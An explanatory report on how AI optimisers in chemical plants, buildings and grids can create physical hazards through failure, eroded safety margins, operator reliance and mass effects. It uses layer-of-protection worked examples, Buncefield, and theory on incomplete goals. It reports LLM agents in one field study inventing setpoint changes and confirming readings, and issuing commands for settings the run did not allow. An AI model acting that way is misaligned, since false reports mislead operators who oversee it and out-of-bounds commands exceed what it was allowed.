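# Can AI built only to optimise performance still create physical safety hazards?

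## How a performance system differs from a safety system

A performance system makes an operation cheaper, faster, more comfortable or less wasteful, while a safety system protects people and property from harm. Companies now sell AI to improve performance in chemical plants, warehouses, delivery services, cars and power grids. Much of it has no safety function and is used for tasks such as cutting fuel bills, shortening routes or keeping a cabin at a pleasant temperature, but the equipment it adjusts can still burn, crush or poison someone. Automatic controls without AI have raised the same problem for decades, and the chemical industry has the most developed vocabulary for describing it.

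*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, compares two products. One optimises a factory's energy consumption, and if it fails, the factory may lose only efficiency. The other detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. The difference is clear in this description but could be harder to see in a working plant, where both products might read the same thermometer and act on the same furnace.

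### Hazards, risks and margins

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a tank of solvent or a moving forklift. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The tank remains a hazard however well people maintain it, but the risk falls if leaks become rarer or fewer people work nearby.

A safety function is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), such functions in a plant stop a hazard from starting, detect its onset and bring the equipment to a safe state, or limit the consequences. Where a safety function depends on an operator taking action, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system.

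A hypothetical reactor normally runs at 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, the reactor shuts down automatically at 100 °C, and the reaction runs out of control at 120 °C. The safety margin is the gap between normal operation and the point where harm becomes likely, here 40 degrees. It leaves room for problems the designers did not foresee, such as a sticking valve, a sensor that reads low, or an unusually reactive batch of raw material. It also costs money whenever the reactor would produce more if it ran hotter.

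### What an optimiser consists of

An optimiser is a system that adjusts settings, schedules or actions to improve a measured goal such as cost, speed, energy use or comfort. It needs a goal, some constraints, measurements of the current state and settings it can change. For the reactor, the goal might be the lowest energy cost per tonne. The optimiser might use measurements of temperature and concentration to adjust the coolant flow and feed rate.

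Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the general problem in a form that, slightly shortened, reads:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_t\in U(x_t),\quad P[x_t\in X_t]\ge 1-\delta_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant at time $t$, and $u_t$ is the settings chosen then. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into settings, and $\phi_t$ is the cost of each step. $U$ is the set of settings the equipment allows, $X_t$ is the set of acceptable states, and $\delta_t$ is the tolerated chance of leaving $X_t$. The optimiser searches for the policy with the lowest expected total cost that keeps the settings within $U$ and the chance of leaving $X_t$ within $\delta_t$.

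This formula can account for danger only through the cost or the set of acceptable states. Bloor and colleagues mention safety, along with quality and regulation, as something the acceptable states may express. An optimiser can therefore respect a safety limit without having a safety function, since the limit only restricts its search for cheaper operation. A danger that nobody wrote into the cost or the constraints, such as slow corrosion in a pipe downstream, has no influence on the result.

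The tolerance also matters. If $\delta_t$ is 0.1% and each step lasts one minute, the constraint permits, on average, up to 1.44 minutes a day outside the limit, which might be acceptable for product purity but unacceptable for pressure. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns a policy from repeated trials, usually handles constraints in a way that satisfies them only on average. A reactor could therefore overheat at times even if its average temperature were acceptable. Bloor and colleagues judge that satisfying constraints only on average is typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

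### The layers of a plant

Industrial plants use layers of control. In the lowest layer, which acts within seconds, a control loop holds one quantity, such as a temperature or a flow, at a target called the setpoint. It usually uses a PID controller, a fixed formula that corrects the gap between measurement and target and involves no learning. Above this layer, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes, optimisation software computes the most profitable operating point from a model of the plant and current prices, and a supervisory controller moves the plant towards it. This traditional kind of optimiser seldom moves valves directly, and instead changes the setpoints that the control loops follow.

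A protection layer is a separate safeguard, such as an alarm, automatic shutdown or relief valve, that acts when normal control has failed. A demand is any event that requires a protection layer to act. HSE distinguishes trips, which detect that the plant has passed a set limit and take it to a safe state, from interlocks, which block a dangerous command before it takes effect. Both should be independent enough of the process control system that one broken sensor or crashed processor cannot disable control and protection together.

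HSE says companies install process control "primarily" for economic reasons, but safety engineers still need to consider it. HSE asks designers to make sure that control failures do not place more demands on the protection than its design anticipated. In a risk assessment, HSE counts control system failure as part of how an accident starts and gives the control system no credit as a safeguard, which affects calculations for the protection layers.

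*OperAItor* (2026), an open-source framework for testing AI agents, simulates a plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. The plant has eight basic control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. When no agent intervened, 18 of the fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an estimated loss of $399,000. Unplanned stops are expensive, so owners have a commercial reason to use AI where a disturbance would otherwise grow into a shutdown.

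### Where AI now sits

In December 2025 nine government agencies, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance on AI in the computers that run physical equipment. Its table of uses places predictive machine learning mostly in the layers near the machinery, where it spots anomalies or forecasts breakdowns. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, appear mostly in the business offices. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

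In October 2025, the automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were directly and autonomously controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a chemical called an amine to remove corrosive gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, tested them, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions in place. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators had to step in much less often. The project fits the description of a performance system, yet its agents run the core of a hazardous process.

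In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant, built from commercial equipment, that dries air for a test chamber. Before any command took effect, fixed code checked that the run allowed that setting, that the value was in range, that no one had recently intervened, and that the change was not too large or too soon. In HSE's terms, this code worked much like an interlock. The agents brought the dew point or temperature into the target band in 12 of 14 runs, and the code refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of those were for a setting that the run did not allow, usually the chilled-water temperature.

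That refusal rate is less alarming than it sounds. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting each run allowed, so some wrong guesses were inevitable, and a badly chosen air temperature in a test chamber would probably have hurt no one. The more useful finding is that an agent with a goal and some knowledge of the plant tries whatever settings that knowledge connects to the goal. On this plant, only the separate code stopped those commands from reaching the equipment.

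### Intended purpose

Engineers classify a system by what the plant relies on it to do. If a risk assessment assumes a lower failure rate for a control system than HSE accepts for ordinary control equipment, HSE treats the system as safety related, whatever its owner bought it for. Product law instead starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

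There are good reasons to rely on a stated purpose. Product law imposes duties before a sale, when the product has no accident record and the maker cannot know every site where it will be used. A stated purpose gives the maker something definite to test against and lets a buyer see which uses fall outside the design. It also makes the legal position predictable, which EU lawmakers wanted when they revised the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in July 2026. They wrote that the Act's earlier definition of a "safety component", the label that can bring an AI system under the Act's heaviest duties, had been too unclear for providers to apply to their own systems. The weakness of relying on purpose is that a hazard depends on what the system is connected to, whatever the provider intended.

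Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation does not count as a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

### Four routes from performance to harm

Failure is the most familiar way for a performance system to hurt someone, and the only one named in the European exception. A controller that feeds the wrong quantities of reagents into a vessel can set off an unintended reaction. HSE uses this example, which involves conventional automation, not AI, to explain why such a controller needs another safeguard behind it.

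A system can also reduce a safety margin while working exactly as designed. If an optimiser raises the invented reactor from 80 to 88 °C to speed up production, it breaks no limit, but the margin before automatic shutdown shrinks from 20 degrees to 12. Companies have a commercial incentive to reduce margins. In November 2026, Evonik described how its COMPAS software, trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios, advises operators at chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp. Such plants often run with margins that use extra energy. The software helps operators find where they can use less, and steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. These margins protect product quality, and a human operator makes the final decision, so COMPAS is evidence of the incentive but not of any injury.

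People or other systems may also come to depend on a performance system, or it may displace an existing safeguard. For example, operators who leave every process upset to an AI agent can lose the skill of running the plant by hand, a risk that CISA and its partner agencies warn about. The system then has an emergent safety role, which is an influence on safety that nobody assigned to it and that comes from its setting, its scale or people's reliance on it.

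Vendors can present a reduced need for experienced operators as a benefit. Honeywell tested its Experion Cognition agents, which act on the operator's behalf when something goes wrong, in a live trial at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the product should widen each operator's responsibilities and give less experienced staff the knowledge to run plants much as a veteran would. Honeywell also promises more safety, so the system isn't built only for performance, and the agents may well handle many upsets better than a tired human would. But a plant that uses the agents to replace experienced operators with less experienced ones has fewer experienced people to call on when the agents are down.

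The last route to a hazard requires many devices acting at once. One electric-car charger that waits for cheap electricity causes no problem, but a hundred thousand chargers following the same price can switch on in the same minute and strain the grid. Each charger works as its maker promised, so an engineer looking for a malfunction would find none, as with the reactor at 88 °C.

These routes can overlap. In at least four of the 14 live runs, the agents sent Joo and Kim messages describing setpoint changes that had never happened. Over three hours and ten minutes, the agents reported five changes, four of them with confirming readings, although no command had gone out. The false reports are a failure in themselves, but in a hazardous plant much of the danger would come from an operator who had come to trust the messages and stopped checking the instruments. If an optimiser had also moved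 the plant closer to its limits, the operator would have less time to discover that the messages were false.

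## When a performance system fails and separate safety layers must catch it

Process engineers assume that ordinary control will sometimes fail, so they rely on separate protection layers to prevent accidents. If a reactor shuts down at 100 °C whatever its controller does, it hardly matters whether a PID loop or an AI agent overheated it. This is the best argument for leaving optimisers out of the strictest class of AI regulation, and the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly rely on separate safety systems.

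A separate safety layer also avoids the need to test a neural network in every state a plant might reach, which nobody can do. A technician can instead test a switch that closes one valve at one temperature. Regulators can concentrate on the few devices that have to work, and companies can improve the rest without a new approval for every software update. This approach depends on how often the control system triggers the protection and whether the two can fail together.

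### What engineers may assume about ordinary control

The two most relevant technical standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and each higher level permits a tenth as many failures.

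Ordinary control has no such grade, but the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) limited what a risk assessment could assume about it. Engineers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they count it as a safeguard against some other fault, the risk reduction they claim for it must be less than tenfold. Both limits remain in the current edition, and engineers still argue about the first, as Ed Marszal discusses in the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy.

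One reason for the limit is that plants often change ordinary control software without the checks a safety system would get. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of industry, trade unions and regulators, gives this reason in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The reason applies at least as well to an optimiser whose vendor retrains it every few months.

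The limit caps how reliable engineers can assume a control system to be, but a real system can be much less reliable than that. The Process Safety Leadership Group wants actual performance data behind any figure, and HSE likewise asks for experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained agent may have little of this evidence. HSE also regards a learning system in direct control of a process as novel and wants an adequate assessment of its risks, even if the system has no safety function.

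### A worked example

Layer-of-protection analysis puts numbers on the argument. Analysts choose one accident, list the events that could start it, estimate how often each event happens, and multiply by the chance that every safeguard fails:

$$f=\sum_i f_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

Here $f$ is the accident rate, $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of starting event $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that protection layer $j$ fails when event $i$ requires it to act. The analysts then compare $f$ with a target.

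Suppose automatic shutdown is the hypothetical reactor's only protection, and the company's target is at most 0.001 runaway reactions a year. Control failures raise the reactor to 100 °C once every ten years on average (0.1 times a year), close to the lowest rate IEC allows anyone to assume. The shutdown system has a 0.005 probability of failing when needed, which is within the SIL 2 range. The expected accident rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years, which meets the target.

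The company now installs an optimiser, and the reactor reaches the shutdown temperature once a year. The accident rate rises to 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years, which is five times the target. The shutdown system is unchanged and still meets its specification, but it can keep the accident rate within the target only up to 0.2 demands a year, twice the rate before the optimiser was installed.

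More frequent testing can offset a higher rate of demands on the shutdown system. The system is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until someone tests it. If such faults arise 0.01 times a year and staff test once a year, each fault lasts six months on average, which gives the failure probability of 0.005 in the example. HSE's rule of thumb is to make the interval between tests about a tenth of the time between demands. A yearly test was enough for one demand a decade, but one demand a year requires a test about every five weeks. If those tests find every fault, the failure probability drops to 0.0005.

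| Situation | Demands a year | Shutdown fails on | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the optimiser | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Optimiser causes more upsets | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Same optimiser, tests every five weeks | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Optimiser halves the original upsets | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |

The last row is a real possibility. Advanced process control uses a model of the plant to coordinate many settings at once, and engineers have long sold it as a way to make plants more stable and safer as well as more profitable. *General Objectives and Benefits of an Advanced Process Control System* is a typical example. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a system will raise or lower the demand rate just from knowing that it exists to save money.

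The plant's own records may take years to show whether an optimiser has made the reactor more dangerous. If the optimiser raises the average rate of demands on the protection system tenfold, from one every ten years to one a year, and demands arrive at random, there is still a 37% chance that none will occur in the first year. HSE wants protection systems to indicate each demand, and a vendor that pooled those records from twenty similar plants would see about 20 demands in a year instead of the expected two.

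The example's target is also lenient. For an explosion at a fuel depot that could kill someone, the highest frequency in the Process Safety Leadership Group's risk table is once in 10,000 years, and a company may accept that only if it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Real plants usually need several layers to reach such low frequencies, so the result depends even more on the assumption that the layers fail independently.

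HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined how fuel storage operators had applied the method. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, it found that the operators had not identified every starting event, so they may have underestimated the demands on their protection. The group also warned about conditions that analysts treat as fixed. A tank can overflow only while it is filling, so an analyst may reduce the estimated risk to reflect the number of fills a year, the usual batch size and the usual level in the tank. All three can change with the business, and a scheduling optimiser could change them in its first week, but the site may not realise that its analysis is no longer valid.

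### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the optimiser and the shutdown system read the same thermometer, which sticks at 80 °C once in 500 years. The optimiser keeps adding heat, and the shutdown system doesn't trip because the reading never rises. This fault adds 0.002 accidents a year, which is four times the reactor's original accident rate and twice its target.

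IEC therefore bars a plant from using one device for both control and protection, where the device's failure would create a demand on the protection, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. IEC mentions sensors and valves as parts that designers often consider sharing. An optimiser's vendor may also have a commercial reason to want the safety system's sensors, since they are already on the plant and tend to be good.

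Two safety layers can also fail together because they depend on the same person. An operator who forgets to stop a transfer may be too busy or too tired to respond to the alarm that follows, so the Process Safety Leadership Group doubts that the same person's response should count as a second safeguard. It also does not count software that reminds operators when a tank is nearly full as a separate safeguard, and it tells analysts to check whether operators have come to rely on the reminder to decide when to act.

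Plants sometimes have to switch off a trip to test or repair it. If a plant keeps running and depends entirely on that trip, IEC requires temporary measures that reduce the risk by at least as much as the trip did. Without them, a shutdown system out of service for 12 weeks in a year misses about 23% of that year's demands, however reliable it is for the other 40 weeks. In the worked example, this would make it 46 times more likely to fail on demand.

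### Buncefield

All of these weaknesses contributed in some form to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. The depot used conventional automation, not machine learning. HSE and the Environment Agency investigated together as the Competent Authority for Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules, and published their account in *Buncefield* after the criminal proceedings ended.

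Tank 912 could hold six million litres of petrol. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. As independent protection, a separate switch above those alarm levels was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm.

The switch dated from July 2004 and had a test lever that a padlock had to hold in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After a test, the unlocked lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch. The gauge was also unreliable, sticking 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking.

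A delivery of petrol into the tank began at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck again, and the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The three alarms depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. The switch did not respond either, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

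The petrol formed a vapour cloud that spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday morning.

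The supervisors had been "working to alarms", letting a tank fill until an alarm sounded before they acted. Sometimes they let the level pass the second alarm, and occasionally the third. They had come to rely on alarms meant to catch lapses in control as their normal method of control. The display and all three alarms depended on the same gauge, so when it stuck, the supervisors lost all of them, including their usual cue to stop filling. The only remaining defence was a separate switch.

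The gauge and the switch were separate pieces of equipment, but the COMAH Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge made the site more dependent on the switch, and the frequently inoperable switch made it more dependent on the gauge. The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same management had failed to track the faults in either. Tank 912 had already been used for about three months in 2004 with a switch that the site knew was broken, and another busy petrol tank had run for at least nine months without one.

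Buncefield also shows a limit of frequent testing. Routine tests left the switch disabled because nobody secured the lever afterwards. Testing every five weeks with the same mistaken procedure would have given staff more chances to disable it.

Commercial pressure played a part. The site was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and tank space was short. Staff believed they had to give priority to two pipelines they did not control, because slowing them might bring a financial penalty. Investigators concluded that keeping the process running had become the main focus. The sentencing judge, however, blamed the failings on slackness, inefficiency and complacency, and said cost cutting had not been a major part of the prosecution's case. A court ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

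A working switch would have stopped the Buncefield overflow whatever the gauge did, which is a fair point in favour of leaving optimisers unclassified. The Major Incident Investigation Board, which investigated the disaster, drew a similar lesson, and its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* include independent, automatic protection against overfilling. Smarter control software might also have helped, since later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading stayed still while fuel was flowing in. But the argument for leaving optimisers unclassified is weak where it assumes that protection included in a design will work when it is needed. Twenty years after the disaster, Fiona Macleod's editorial in the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Buncefield* (2025) still challenges managers to explain how they stop temporary fixes from hiding danger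 signals.

### The accident record for advanced control

Buncefield is evidence about protection layers, but it cannot show how often AI defeats them. Neither of two American refinery explosions is a confirmed case of AI doing so. The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) names six safety issues in the 2018 explosion at Superior, Wisconsin. They include safeguards for unusual phases of operation, process knowledge and brittle fracture, but not advanced process control or machine learning. The board attributed the 2015 explosion at Torrance, California, to several gaps in process safety management, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

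None of these three accidents is a confirmed AI case, but three is far too small a sample to estimate a rate, and other investigations or databases of AI incidents may contain cases. Accident reports are also unlikely to reveal the problem in the worked example, because when an optimiser causes an upset and the shutdown system works, there is no accident to investigate, even if such upsets have become ten times more common.

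### What governments advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions because the models can be unreliable. An LLM can invent a plausible but false reading and pass it to an operator. An optimiser that raises a temperature to save money is not making a safety decision in the usual sense, but it may cause the next event that the shutdown system has to respond to.

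Other parts of the guidance cover that case better. The agencies write that adding AI to a plant "inevitably generates new failure states", and they want operators to include these in their existing safety procedures. In the worked example, this means adding new starting events to the analysis. The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. A model's accuracy can drift as the plant changes, so an analysis made at installation may not stay valid.

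The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to one demand in ten, or one in a hundred at best. As a rough estimate, an operator who stopped nine out of ten of the optimiser's dangerous moves would cut demands on the reactor's shutdown system from 1 a year back to 0.1. But the operator would need enough time to respond and a source of information other than the AI. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

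The guidance, which was still online in June 2026, is voluntary, so companies can ignore all of it. The agencies also note that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

Even this guidance contains an example of how a commercial purpose can narrow an assessment. It describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead to reduce downtime and maintenance costs. Under the heading of poor predictions, it lists only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, and not the risk that the AI misses a fault and the generator keeps running.

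## How an optimiser that works as designed can use up safety margins

Protection layers deal with control failures. An optimiser can also make a plant more dangerous while everything is working, because the cheapest way to run equipment is often close to one of its limits.

### Why the best operating point is often at a limit

In a simple case, a process's profit depends on one setting, such as a temperature, which must not exceed a limit $L$. If profit rises with temperature all the way to $L$, the most profitable permitted temperature is $L$ itself. If profit peaks at a lower temperature, perhaps because the product starts to degrade, the optimiser stops there and the limit makes no difference. Real plants have many settings and limits. When the goal and the constraints are all linear, as in much production planning, at least one of the best solutions lies at a corner of the permitted region,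 where several limits meet.

Optimisation software can also calculate how much more profit a slightly looser limit would bring, which economists call the limit's shadow price. A manager can use it to see what each degree of a temperature margin costs, but not what the margin is worth, unless someone has put that value into the goal. If a margin appears in neither the goal nor the constraints, the optimiser can't distinguish it from waste. Suppose an operator runs a process 12 degrees below its limit because one valve sometimes sticks. If nobody entered the valve into the model, the optimiser will treat those 12 degrees as unused capacity.

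Real processes fluctuate, so engineers aim somewhat below the limit. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the target is

$$m=L-z\sigma$$

where $m$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the limit. Choosing $z$ amounts to choosing how often the process may exceed the limit. It is the same choice as the tolerance $\delta_t$ in the general formula for an optimiser.

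### A worked example

A process has a limit of 100 and runs at a mean of 88 with a standard deviation of 3. The limit is four standard deviations above the mean, and the process exceeds it about 0.003% of the time, or 17 minutes a year. The company then installs better control, which halves the standard deviation to 1.5. If the operator left the mean at 88, the process would almost never reach the limit. But the company bought the system to produce more, so the operator raises the mean to 95.5. The limit is now three standard deviations above the mean, and the process exceeds it about 0.135% of the time, or almost 12 hours a year, which is about 43 times as long as before.

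An operator keeping the old risk would have stopped at 94, since 100 − 4 × 1.5 = 94. The company could therefore have had six of the 7.5 extra units without exceeding the limit more often, and the whole increase in risk comes from the last 1.5 units. The control system did what its vendor promised, and a report that variation had halved and output had risen would be accurate.

These figures cover only ordinary variation. Suppose an unforeseen fault, such as a partly blocked cooling pipe, raises the mean by five units until someone finds it.

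| Operation | Mean | Standard deviation | Time above 100 normally | Time above 100 during the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before better control | 88 | 3 | 0.003% | 1% |
| Better control, same mean | 88 | 1.5 | practically none | practically none |
| Better control, old risk kept | 94 | 1.5 | 0.003% | 25% |
| Better control, operator's choice | 95.5 | 1.5 | 0.135% | 63% |

Even with a mean of 94, which keeps the calculated risk at its old level, the process exceeds its limit a quarter of the time during the fault. The original margin of 12 units protected the plant against both fluctuations and unexpected events, but a calculation based on the standard deviation accounts only for the fluctuations.

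Steadier control has an advantage, because the process overshoots by less when it crosses the limit. At 95.5 it passes 103 as often as the old process did, and it passes any higher value less often. If 100 is a cautious limit and harm begins at 110, the new process could be safer in normal operation, provided the variation is still normally distributed that far from the mean. Whether the operator has made the plant more dangerous therefore depends on where harm begins, which the optimiser may have no information about.

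### Drift towards the boundary

Safety researchers described how people use up safety margins long before companies used machine learning to control equipment. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the edge of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may happen. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, both of which push work towards the edge of acceptable performance. People also keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Under steady pressure, these variations add up to a systematic migration towards that edge.

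Protection layers can hide this movement. If someone weakens one of a plant's several layers, nothing visible happens, so the next person has no reason to be more careful. Rasmussen used the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge as an example. Decisions about equipment, truck loads and passenger numbers reduced the ship's stability, while decisions about timetables and berths changed how the crew docked. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to be cost-effective, and few of them could have seen how the decisions combined.

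Rasmussen also doubted that widening a safety margin would help for long, because people adapt to it, as he thought they had adapted to radar and anti-lock brakes. David Woods, an American researcher on how people work with complex systems, describes a similar pattern in his "law of stretched systems", which says that organisations use each improvement to work harder or faster until the system is again running at capacity. The operator in the worked example did this by using a steadier process to raise output.

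The evidence for drift comes largely from accidents. Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Such reports leave out companies that faced the same pressure but had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which makes the theory more precise, but a simulation built on Rasmussen's assumptions can't measure how common drift is in real companies.

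The theory also applies only partly to software. An optimiser can compare thousands of settings every few minutes, so it may reach a boundary much sooner than a workforce would. But it does not get used to breaking a written rule, as the supervisors at Buncefield did when they let petrol rise past one alarm after another. Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a large margin that pressure would wear away unpredictably. An optimiser could be good at working close to a known boundary if its constraints included the right limits.

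Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen without any component failing. In one of her examples, a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water of a chemical reactor. Its programmers had been told to make it leave every setting unchanged if a fault appeared anywhere in the plant. A gearbox signalled low oil just after the computer had added catalyst and started to increase the cooling. The computer kept the settings where they were, as specified, and the reactor overheated. The computer was conventional automation. Leveson developed an analysis method, STPA, to find hazards like this one. A more recent example is the Tesla software, recalled in 2022, that let cars roll through stop signs by design.

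### What happens to things the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about incomplete goals. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Once the robot reaches the limit of its resources, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

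They first show that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the goal has fallen to its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in the goal, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

In an example with invented numbers, a plant's owner values production $a$ and safety margin $b$ equally, so the total value is $a+b$. The plant's resources limit it to $a^2+b^2\le100$. At the start, production is 4 and the margin is 9.2, for a total of 13.2. The owner tells the optimiser only about production. As production rises to 7.1, the margin falls to 7.1 and the total rises to its maximum of 14.1, so the early results would look good to the owner. The optimiser continues until production is 10 and the margin is zero, which reduces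 the total to 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further and gives conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. The robot must pursue its fixed goal without end, and at least one attribute missing from that goal must be able to fall far enough. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Few plant optimisers meet all these conditions, because their valves have fixed ranges, shutdown systems interrupt them, and managers revise their targets. The missing attribute must also compete with the goal, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, insulating a pipe both saves energy and keeps the water hot. The theorem explains why optimisation can erode an unmentioned margin, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real plants.

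Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. The robot could hold constant every attribute that the goal does not mention, but they acknowledge that this is difficult when these attributes are many and unknown. Or a person could keep revising the goal so that it always covers what currently matters most. This works in their model if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In a plant, the equivalent would be to limit the size of each adjustment and review the goal regularly.

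Later theoretical work has found that small mistakes in a goal can be enough to cause bad outcomes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a reward function gives slight credit for reaching an intermediate step. The best policy under that reward stays at the intermediate step instead of going on to the real goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the error allowed in a goal, some version of the goal within that error is catastrophic. The catastrophic goal in the proof is artificial, however, and according to the paper, the most natural approximations are probably well aligned.

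Engineers meet a milder form of the problem in ordinary buildings. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) designed a learning controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. Rewarding the controller for using less energy than its target could have led it to keep a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable. They therefore penalised discomfort and energy use above the target, but gave no reward for using less. They could penalise discomfort because a thermometer can detect an uncomfortable room within minutes.

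### Writing the margin into the constraints

Engineers can respond by writing a safety margin into the constraints. In the worked example, they could forbid any mean above 94, or above 88, and the optimiser would search for savings elsewhere. A written constraint can also be more reliable than a habit, since a new manager might not know why the old operators stayed at 88.

By 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had AI controlling the cooling of Google's data centres. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues then adapted the system for two sites run with the building-equipment company Trane (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). One was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the system generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits. Neural networks predicted how much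 energy each combination would use and whether it would push a temperature, flow or other measurement past a limit. The system discarded those that seemed likely to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it before it reached the equipment. Fixed rules decided how many chillers to run, because a wrong decision could not be reversed for two hours. If no safe action remained, control returned to the conventional program, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

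The team alternated daily between the AI and the conventional program for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the mixed-use site. It kept measurements within their limits about as often as the conventional program did. The survey notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe its algorithm as similar to theirs.

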